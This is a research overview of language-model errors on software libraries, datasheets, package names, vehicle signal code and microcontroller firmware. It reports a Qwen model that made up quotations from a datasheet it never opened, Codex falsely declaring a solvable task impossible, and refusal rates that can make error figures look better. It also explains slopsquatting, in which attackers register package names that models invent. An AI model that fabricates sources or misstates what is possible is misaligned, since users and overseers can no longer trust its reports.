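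*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) compares models' performance on stable and evolving functions in three very popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Stable functions were identical in every version covered, while developers had added, removed or altered the evolving ones. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. Averaged over several tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. So models make more errors on evolving functions even when the library as a whole is well documented.

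The gap was widest for the most recent releases, and the researchers found that closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain it. People have had less time to publish examples for recent releases, so rarity may partly explain the wider gap, though the study did not test this. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with extended reasoning, scores rose but the gap remained.

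Stating the required version in the prompt did not help. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, improved the models' choice of function by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the version number leads models to change their answers but does not give them the information to change them correctly.

They also sorted the wrong answers. The figures below are shares of all answers when a model had to name an evolving function from its description.

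| Library | Invented name, GPT-5.1 | Invented name, GPT-5.5 | Wrong real function, GPT-5.1 | Wrong real function, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 34.2% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| NumPy | 9.1% | 1.5% | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| SciPy | 20.3% | 3.8% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Invented names fell by about four-fifths between the two models, but the use of real but incorrect functions fell by only 20% to 39%. With GPT-5.5, incorrect functions were the more common error in all three libraries. These remaining errors are harder to catch. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a familiar function still runs in the newer version and passes automatic checks, so neither the model nor the programmer gets any sign that a lookup is needed.

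Documentation still helps newer models. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of changed library functions, providing structured documentation improved results more than using a larger model, a different model family or prompts that encouraged reasoning.

Extra information doesn't reduce every kind of error equally. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written software tests in several programming languages, found that added context changed the mix of invented packages, invented functions and wrong arguments. Web access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In an example from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), the coding assistant Zencoder could search the internet but failed a task where the right function depended on the PyTorch version.

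### Retrieval from datasheets

A program can turn the documentation for AWS and Azure functions into a clean list of names and arguments. But most hardware facts are in PDF datasheets, and how well a model can use those depends heavily on the question.

Current models are good at finding a single value in a datasheet. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Ye and Lin, two engineers at the chip maker Infineon, asked models for 25 values from the datasheets of three sensors, including a discontinued one they chose because they expected little about it in training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted all 25 values correctly in each of three attempts. Their answers also exposed mistakes in the answer key, where three of the five values that a person had recorded for the discontinued sensor were wrong. One was a supply current of 7.5 mA, taken from the wrong row, where the datasheet gives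 6 mA.

In *DS2Agent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 100 questions about ten components, including a clock chip and a temperature sensor. It scored 87 with the datasheets converted to plain text, and 97 when it could also query structured models of each device. The researchers' system had built these models from the same datasheets and checked them against the datasheets' worked examples and formulas. Questions about timing improved most, from 16 to 20 out of 20. The components are widely used, so DeepSeek may already have known some of the answers.

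Questions that combine several values are much harder. In *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification*, Qiao and Dick (2026) had GPT-5.4 check whether the parts in seven circuit designs would work together, using 34 datasheets with 1,210 pages. A check counted as correct only if it used the right values and procedure and reached the right conclusion. When the researchers uploaded the datasheets and asked, only 14.9% of the checks were correct, largely because the model never made some checks that the prompt did not list. With explicit criteria for each check, 62.7% were correct. The researchers' own system, which gives the model only the relevant values, keeps each value attached to its operating conditions, and leaves the arithmetic to a Python script, reached 97.5%.

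None of the three methods used a value from outside the datasheets and the material supplied, so the remaining errors were not invented facts. In one case, retrieval supplied the current rating of pins that tolerate 5 volts and the voltage levels of 3.3-volt pins, and the model combined them as if they applied to the same pin. An engineer who checked each number against the datasheet would find it there.

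### When the table comes out wrong

Some errors arise before the model reads anything. A retrieval system usually converts a PDF to text and splits it into chunks, which can separate a number from the heading that gives it meaning. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested this on a 780-page financial report and found that 18.0% of the chunks lost their units after ordinary splitting. A method that recognises tables cut this to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the chunks with numbers still had no heading to show which year they belonged to. A datasheet could similarly lose a column heading such as "minimum" or "maximum", or the supply voltage at which a limit applies. Better searching cannot restore this information, because every retrieval method works from the same converted text.

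Users of a commercial service often can't inspect that text. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026), a companion paper, notes that remote AI services do not reveal how they convert a PDF. The PDF's layout matters too. Bob Martin of Microchip reported in Fierce Sensors that code requests failed more often for devices whose datasheets use an old two-column format with split columns and hyphenated words.

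Models also misread tables and graphs when they receive the original PDF. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 questions from professionals in ten fields, including engineering and manufacturing. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully answered 30.7% of them. The test includes only questions that at least two leading models got badly wrong, so this result does not give an error rate for ordinary documents. The most common failure was reading the wrong cell, row or column, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headings. In a question about a datasheet graph with logarithmic scales, models found the right graph but read implausible values from it.

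In another question, the document contradicted common practice by advising against brad-point drill bits for pipe made of a particular titanium alloy, and every model recommended them anyway. GPT-4o showed the opposite weakness in 2024, when it abandoned correct calls when given irrelevant documentation. A model given a manual may therefore follow either the manual or its prior knowledge, and the two are likely to conflict when a device is unusual.

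### When the right document is missing

Ye and Lin tested what happens when retrieval fails completely. In 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, the researchers either returned empty pages or secretly substituted the datasheet of a different component. The models answered in only 8 runs. This suggests much more caution than GPT-4o showed, although a datasheet for the wrong kind of component is easier to recognise than documentation for a similar function. All 8 answers were wrong. Six matched the substitute datasheet, as when Claude answered a question about a light sensor's operating temperature with a row from a motor driver's table.

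A quotation doesn't prove that the model opened the file. In an early version of Infineon's system, a formatting setting stopped a Qwen model from using its tools. The model gave the right values from memory and made up source text for them. The engineers noticed only because they had a log of every tool call. Searching the intended datasheet for the quoted words also helps. In the runs with a substituted datasheet, the models recorded 11 quotations, none of which appears in the intended one.

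These checks work only if the right document exists. The Espressif customer's boards went into production before any documentation mentioned 1.8-volt flash, so there was no correct document to retrieve. A search then might well have found the manual for a similar module with 3.3-volt flash, and a model could have quoted it accurately and still given the wrong voltage for these boards.

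## Invented software packages and niche questions: error rates in 2026

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Researchers can use a script to check whether the packages named in hundreds of thousands of AI-written programs exist. There is no such list for checking register values or wiring advice, which is partly why researchers have measured invented package names far more thoroughly than errors in either.

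Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known early measurement in 2025. They had 16 models from mid-2023 to mid-2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same 39,969 prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Half the prompts were about Python and half about JavaScript. About half came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The models answered in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the suspect package names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if no package had it when the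 model gave its answer, even if someone created one later.

By this count, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names the models gave were invented. The paper's May 2026 version had reported 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction concerned packages that are installed under one name and used in code under another. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`. The earlier version had counted correct import lines like this as inventions.

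Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024. That comparison probably makes the newer models look better than they are, because only their figures were corrected. Under the older method, their rates run from 4.61% to 6.08%, all above GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, though outdated package lists account for a small part of the difference. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The clearest improvement is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.80%, within the range of the commercial models.

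### Mentions, answers and refusals

The ranking of the five models depends on what one counts. The last column below leaves out refusals and is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Prompts that led to an invented name | Refusals | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
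| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per prompt. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it lowers the rate per prompt because it counts as a prompt without an error. Excluding refusals moves GPT-5.4-mini to the middle of the group. It named fewer packages, about 71 per 100 answers compared with 93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it had fewer chances to invent one, which kept it out of last place.

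The rate per mention is useful for deciding whether to trust a particular package name, and the rate per answer for deciding whether to run a whole program. Neither measures whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Churilov counts any response without usable code as a refusal, including empty ones, and ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. If the model tended to refuse harder questions, answering them all would have raised its rate per mention.

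The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. On the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, 2.28% and 3.10% of package mentions were invented, compared with 4.79% and 5.44% on the two sets written by a language model. Every model also invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming allows more plausible wrong names, but did not test this.

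### When someone registers an invented name

An invented package name normally does little harm, because the installation fails with an error. But anyone with an email address can publish a package. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and upload malicious packages under those names. The next person to follow the same suggestion gets no error, and the attacker's code runs on their computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

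All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by one character. One registration could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of these names. About six months later, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the 25 to reserve them. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. Finding a name in a registry therefore doesn't prove that the package is safe or that it is the one the model should have suggested.

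### Questions chosen to be hard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues report much higher error rates in *HALLUHARD*, a test published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers.

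Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each factual statement. An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini then searched for the source and read it, including PDFs. A statement counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it, even if the statement itself was true. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of these three domains and checked up to five statements per answer.

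Averaged over all four domains, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. These were the two strongest models in the test.

To test the judge's reliability, two people checked more than 120 statements from ten answers to research questions. The judge's decisions matched their joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the cited source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the statement. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same two questions. On 100 legal statements, another annotator accepted 94% and 86% of the judge's decisions. The judge was sometimes too strict, and rejected one real physics article because the citation ended on page 644 instead of 645. The measured error rates are accurate enough to separate 30% from 60%, but differences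 of a few points between models may mean little.

### Code in four languages

For code, Fan and colleagues looked for three kinds of invention:

- an instruction to install a package or version that does not exist
- a line that imports a package that does not exist, or something that a real package does not contain
- a call to a function that does not exist, or to a real one with an invented argument

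An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invention of any kind. The judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, reads complete answers because a program may define its own functions, and a web search for their names would not find them. Its instructions also require it to flag incorrect claims about what a function does, so the third check is somewhat broader than the list suggests.

Fan and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators for code. This is a weakness, since GPT-5-mini without web search hallucinated in 54.7% of its own coding answers. The table gives the share of answers the judge marked as hallucinations.

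| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 22.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 22.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 11.3% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 15.8% |

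Python has far more public code than Scala or Elixir, and nearly every model in the test hallucinated least in Python. This fits the results on cloud functions, where models made more errors on rarer functions. But the pattern is not consistent, since Opus 4.5 did better in Elixir than in R, which has many more users.

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in every programming language except Python, where the rate rose from 22.7% to 30.0%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2's increase in Python was 11 answers out of about 150, so it may be partly chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse on code than its ordinary one, at 74.6% against 67.8%. More reasoning did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Fan and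 colleagues point out that models with stronger reasoning tend to write longer answers, which contain more statements that can be wrong.

Calls that used invented functions or arguments were more common than invented packages. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because a function's name appears all over the web, while the details of how it behaves may appear only in the full documentation. Similarly, a chip's part number may be easy to find online while the meaning of its individual bits is only in its full documentation.

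In the three domains with citations, later answers contained more hallucinations. A model's previous answers are part of its input, and on research questions between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. In coding, hallucinations decreased as conversations narrowed from a broad request to build something to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. Troubleshooting a device could follow either pattern, because the questions get narrower but each new step may rest on a mistaken first diagnosis, as it did when ChatGPT misread the flash protection error on freeflyer's board.

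### What web search fixes

Web search halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on code, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but did not lower Opus 4.5's, which rose by 20 answers in 600, a change small enough that it could be chance. The study does not establish why the two models differ. One possible explanation is that a model searches only when its confidence is low, so it does not check a function name it has invented with high confidence. Deciding when to look up documentation posed the same problem in the cloud-function experiments.

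On the research questions, search was more effective at reducing false citations than at making statements agree with their sources. It cut the share of Opus 4.5's statements that cited a source that did not exist or did not match the citation from 38.6% to 7.0%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's statements and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

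Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a search result. They could find a paper, and perhaps read its summary, without seeing the relevant page. A model with the same limitation could cite the right datasheet and still give a register value from memory, much as the Qwen model in Infineon's system did.

### Obscure things and things that do not exist

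Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known items, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often when the item was fictitious and gave more wrong answers when it was real but obscure.

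Their explanation is that a fictitious item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves just enough to seem familiar. The model then has some chance of guessing the obscure item correctly, and tests are usually scored in a way that rewards guessing. This agrees with what researchers at Anthropic saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer.

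Testing a chatbot with a made-up part number could give false reassurance, because a model that correctly answers that no such chip exists may still invent an address for a real but obscure one.

GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

### How 4% and 30% can both be right

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies. It invented 3.63% of its package names in Churilov's test, and 62.5% of its coding answers in the test by Fan and colleagues contained a hallucination. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of package names and the second is a share of whole answers. But Haiku's rate in the package study was only 2.34% even when counted per prompt, so most of the gap must have other causes.

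One difference between the studies is the range of errors they counted. Churilov checked only package names, and Haiku gave about 76 of them per 100 prompts. Fan and colleagues' judge also checked versions, functions and arguments, and a single program may contain dozens of these. If an answer has nine such details and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96⁹, or about 31%.

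The questions differ too. Many of Churilov's came from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about everyday problems. An example from Fan and colleagues asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for networked computers to pass information to one another. If fewer than five exist, a model can list five only by inventing some or including libraries that do something else. A registry lookup is also a more dependable check than a language model's verdict, and Haiku used reasoning in only one of the studies.

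Neither study measures answers about hardware, so someone with a question about a motor driver can't take 4% or 30% as the chance that the answer is wrong. But a long answer can be unreliable even if each detail in it is probably right. If a start-up sequence sets nine registers and each setting has a 96% chance of being correct, the sequence fails almost a third of the time.

### Models released since

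Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced. Companies publish their own hallucination rates for newer models, but these can change with the method of measurement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%. Later the same day, OpenAI changed the figure to 2% and lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance.

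*AA-Omniscience* allows a fairer comparison because one testing company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on many companies' models. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, engineering and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that models answer without tools, so the benchmark measures what a model can recall and how it responds when it can't recall the answer.

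Three figures describe each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

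In spring 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it didn't get right. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

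Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader with 79% accuracy, has a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. This is a large improvement on GPT-5.5, and on a harder test, since the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. (The score belongs to a service that can pass some questions to a second model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests.)

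But those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% that Fable 5.2 did not get right. When it lacks a fact, it is still more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain or answer in part. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it can be wrong on at most about 4% of all the questions. However, its net score is no higher than 64, so it leaves roughly a third or more of the questions without a full answer. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

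For everyday questions, Fable 5.2's accuracy may be worth more than Gemini's caution. Caution matters more for a thinly documented device, because the model will often lack the relevant fact and its answer needs to make that clear.

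## Code to stop a car's wipers when the hood is open

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, published in August 2025, researchers at the Technical University of Munich asked ten models for a Python program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers as soon as the hood is open. At first, the leading models invented names for parts of the car. When the researchers supplied a list of real names, those models picked the wrong one from the list instead.

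The function protects people's hands. A motor drives the wipers through a set of moving arms called the linkage, and Mercedes-Benz's *Opening and closing the bonnet* warns that if the wipers start while the hood is open, "you may be trapped by the wiper linkage". According to Mazda's *Wiper Blades*, wipers set to AUTO may move when someone touches or wipes the windscreen over the rain sensor, even if nobody touches the wiper lever. Some cars already have the function the researchers asked for. Operation CHARM's *GF82.30-P-3010LE Wiper Stop Function*, a copy of a workshop manual page, describes a car in which a switch detects the open hood and the control unit immediately stops driving the wiper motor until the hood closes.

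### The task and the three prompts

The program has to call functions from a software kit and refer to parts of the car by their standard names. The kit, for writing vehicle apps in Python, comes from the open-source project Eclipse Velocitas. The project's *A Python SDK for Vehicle app* describes the kit as still in alpha, an early stage of development. Some names in the kit have also changed. The researchers' code imports a module called `sdv`, while the project's tutorial, *Python Vehicle App Development*, imports `velocitas_sdk`. One of GPT-4o's answers failed on a path that seems to use the newer name, so some of the errors may be version mismatches rather than inventions.

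The standard names come from the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), a catalogue from the industry alliance COVESA. The program should read `Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen` and then change `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`.

The researchers tried three prompts:

- a one-line request for a complete program
- the same request with a list of about 20 signals, covering the hood and the front wipers
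- a request to complete a code skeleton, with the same list of signals

The skeleton contained the imports, the start-up code and two empty functions to fill in. When a program failed, the researchers gave the model feedback, including error messages, and asked it to fix the code, up to four times.

Each program started with a score of 1.0. It lost 0.2 for an error that stopped it from compiling or running, such as a missing import, and 0.1 for using a wrong signal or misusing one.

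Seven small models that ran offline, including versions of StarCoder and CodeLlama, produced no sensible code even with the skeleton. The table shows the scores of the other three models, all from OpenAI, for the first answer and the repairs.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 |
| With signal list | 0.4, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 |
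| With list and skeleton | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

With the one-line prompt, all three models used signals that do not exist, and none scored above 0.5. Repairs sometimes made a program worse, because fixing one error introduced several others. Only the skeleton led to working programs, from GPT-4o after two repairs and from GPT-4.1 after one.

Some of this improvement came from having fewer chances to lose points, because the skeleton already contained the imports and start-up code, where the models had made many of their 0.2-point errors. An engineer using an unfamiliar kit could still get the same benefit by giving the model a working example from the kit's maker.

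### A real signal with the wrong meaning

With the list, all three models stopped inventing signals, but they used `Wiping.System.Mode` where the task required `Wiping.Mode`. Both signals are real, and Eclipse Leda's *Front*, a reference page for the windscreen signals, explains how they differ.

| Signal | What it sets | Values mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| `Wiping.Mode` | The mode that the driver requests | OFF, SLOW, MEDIUM, FAST, INTERVAL, RAIN_SENSOR |
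| `Wiping.System.Mode` | The detailed behaviour of the wiper system | STOP_HOLD, WIPE, PLANT_MODE, EMERGENCY_STOP |

The researchers' list gave only the signals' names, which weren't enough to identify the right "Mode" unless the model's training had covered the catalogue. Similarly, in the experiments on cloud functions, a function's name alone helped a small model much less than the name with its arguments.

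Despite its safe-sounding name, the STOP_HOLD value of `Wiping.System.Mode` could be dangerous here. It makes the wipers move to a target position and then stay there, so the linkage could move while someone's hand is in it. EMERGENCY_STOP stops the wipers immediately. A program that set the signal to this value might work, although the researchers counted the signal as wrong. They do not report which values the models wrote.

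An invented signal is easier to catch than a misused real one. When GPT-4o made up a signal called `SystemState`, the program stopped with an error because no such attribute existed. Some misuses of real signals also caused errors, as when GPT-4.1 gave a number to a signal that takes text. But writing an acceptable value to the wrong signal may not cause an error. Even a meaningless value may be accepted. In Eclipse Leda's sample session, the software returns "OK" when `Wiping.Mode` is set to "Foo". A reviewer who looked up `Wiping.System.Mode` in the catalogue would find it there, and would have to compare its description with that of `Wiping.Mode` to notice the mistake.

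### "Wipers are still on"

Codex never produced a working program. Its first attempt with the skeleton used the wrong signal. After each of the next two attempts, the researchers recorded the remaining fault as "Wipers are still on, when hood is open". They list no crash for either attempt, so this is a silent error. Its cause is unclear. Codex may have had a wrong fact about a signal, or it may have reasoned wrongly about when to switch the wipers off.

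Codex then answered that the task was impossible with the signals on the list. This was false, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had solved it with the same list.

Both faulty programs scored 0.9. A program whose only fault was a missing import would score 0.8, even though its developer would see the error on the first run. The score therefore measures how close a program is to being finished, not how dangerous it is.

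A perfect score doesn't guarantee safety either. A program that sets the wipers to OFF once, when the hood opens, meets the prompt's requirement. But if someone then moves the wiper lever, the wipers could start again with the hood still open. The function described in the workshop manual prevents this by blocking the motor for as long as the hood is open. The program would be unsafe for a person working under the hood, even though it contains no invented facts or faulty reasoning.

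The programs also controlled a software interface rather than a real wiper motor. Eclipse Velocitas explains that when an app writes a signal, a separate vehicle service is needed to act on it.

The study covers one task, with one series of attempts for each model and prompt, and newer models have replaced all those it tested. It is good evidence that these errors occur but gives little indication of how often.

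### Choosing from longer lists

Two later studies measured how well models choose among real signals. Researchers from the Munich group worked on both, so neither is fully independent of the wiper study.

In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) had models select signals for testing a system that detects a child left alone in a parked car. GPT-4o-mini chose exactly the four correct signals from a shortlist of 16, but from the full catalogue of 982 it chose only two of them and added four wrong ones. Vicuna-7B, a small older model, found all four both times but added 7 wrong signals from the shortlist and 19 from the catalogue.

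Petrovic and Knoll (2026) report results for GPT-5 in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*. A retrieval program shortlisted signals whose descriptions resembled the task, and GPT-5 then chose from the shortlist.

| Type of signal | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| VSS | 100% | About 90% |
| CAN-FD | 90% | 80% |

CAN-FD is a network that carries messages between a car's control units, and the meaning of those messages depends on the vehicle. GPT-5 was reliable when the signals were standard and the list of them was about as long as the one in the wiper study, but it made errors when the list was longer or the signals were specific to one vehicle. This is consistent with the wiper study, although the results do not show whether the wrong signals GPT-5 gave were similar to the correct ones or unrelated to them.

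Longer tasks also led to errors. Zyberaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to write test programs for the child-detection system. All three could produce a correct program within three attempts when it had to cover one or two requirements, but only GPT-4.1 succeeded when it had to cover three. The failed programs contained either attributes that do not exist or faulty logic, such as ending a procedure under the wrong conditions. GPT-5 did worse here than the older GPT-4.1, but a single combination of requirements is too little evidence to rank them.

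### Examples help more than lists

A larger benchmark supports the finding about the skeleton. In *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 tasks, covering 17 vehicle functions at three levels of difficulty each. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different parts of a long set of instructions and compared its programs with solutions by experienced car developers. On CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between programs that runs from 0 to 1, its programs scored 0.284 with no instructions, 0.264 with only a list of 745 vehicle functions, 0.429 with only worked examples, and 0.491 with the full instructions. The list helped slightly on three other similarity measures, but much less than the examples.

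These scores do not measure whether the programs worked. Changing `Wiping.Mode` to `Wiping.System.Mode` adds one word, so a program with that mistake would look almost identical to the correct solution. The researchers also made minor adjustments to the code to make it valid before scoring it.

In *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues, 2025), a generated program ran on a modified Volkswagen ID. Buzz on a test bench and switched on the hazard lights when a camera detected a person. The prompt included a code template and an example of how to set a signal, and the signal catalogue had only 64 entries. This shows that the approach can work for one simple function with few signals to confuse.

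### Checks that look beyond the name

*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of automatic check. A validator looks up each signal in the catalogue and checks the format and range of its value. It should reject an invented signal, but it would accept `Wiping.System.Mode` with a permitted value.

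The other check compares the order of events in the program with safety rules, such as a rule that the car must not accelerate after detecting a pedestrian. In one of the researchers' examples, the program brakes when a lidar (a laser sensor) detects a pedestrian, but the car has only a camera. "Lidar detected a pedestrian" may be a valid signal, but this car can't produce it, so the car would probably not brake. The check catches the fault because the rules require a sensing step before the detection.

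Petrovic and Knoll report results for this approach on three deliberately faulty programs, including that one. GPT-5 detected and corrected the faults with up to 100% success, and Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, two models that companies can run on their own computers, reached 80–90% over 10 runs. However, a language model also writes the description of events that the rules check, so the check could miss a fault if that description is wrong. The check also depends on someone having thought of the right rule beforehand.

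Simpler checkers can mislead even on production code. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, used 822 functions from the car supplier AUMOVIO to compare AI-written code with the engineers' own. Their checkers searched for patterns based on industry coding standards. The AI-written C functions averaged 1.22 to 1.80 rule violations, depending on the model, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' C functions.

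Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI code was safer. Code scored better on the checkers when it had visible precautions, such as a test in each function that its inputs were valid. The engineers often left out this test because another part of the program already ensured that the inputs were valid. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. The researchers did not compile any of the AI-written functions or test whether they worked, so a function that left the wipers running with the hood open could have had no violations.

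## Code for microcontroller boards

Microcontroller boards are cheap enough that researchers can load a generated program onto one, press a button or move a sensor, and see whether the hardware responds correctly. In the first large test, in 2023, most of GPT-4's programs for a fairly new sensor failed. By November 2026, the best model wrote working firmware for more than nine in ten tasks, but those tasks used well-documented parts and the model had compiler feedback on its errors.

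### Real sensors in 2023

Englhardt, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each write 50 programs for each of three sensors, 450 in all. The programs were for the Arduino Uno, a board popular with beginners. The models got one prompt per program and no chance to correct mistakes. To test the programs, the researchers mounted two identical sensors side by side, ran the model's program on one and their own on the other, and compared the readings.

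With the simplest sensor, a resistor that responds to light, every program that compiled also worked, and the GPT models' programs always compiled. Both GPT models made some errors with an ultrasonic rangefinder. The third device, a motion sensor called the LSM6DSO, was much harder. A program communicates with it over I2C, a two-wire link between chips, and must use the right address, write configuration values to the sensor's registers, and multiply the raw readings by a constant that depends on the configuration.

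GPT-3.5's programs for the motion sensor compiled, but none gave valid readings. Every one contained at least one invented register address or configuration value, and 38% used the wrong I2C address. GPT-4 produced a working I2C interface to the sensor in 66% of its 50 trials, but only 16% of its programs gave correct readings. Another 16% converted the readings wrongly, so they printed plausible numbers that were off by a fixed factor.

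Englhardt and colleagues point out that the LSM6DSO motion sensor came out in 2018 and that the GPT models' training data ended in 2021, so the models had probably seen far less about it than about the rangefinder. But the motion sensor also needs more steps, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In their less formal trials, GPT-4 had mixed results on obscure chips. It could describe the registers of the AD5933, an impedance-measuring chip with few examples online, though it copied some of its explanations straight from datasheets. It sometimes got the size of a group of bits wrong. It could not give the I2C address of the MAX9611, a little-used amplifier. For the popular BME280 weather sensor, it gave the right operating voltage but the wrong absolute maximum ratings. A user can't safely check these ratings by experiment, because exceeding them may permanently damage the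 chip.

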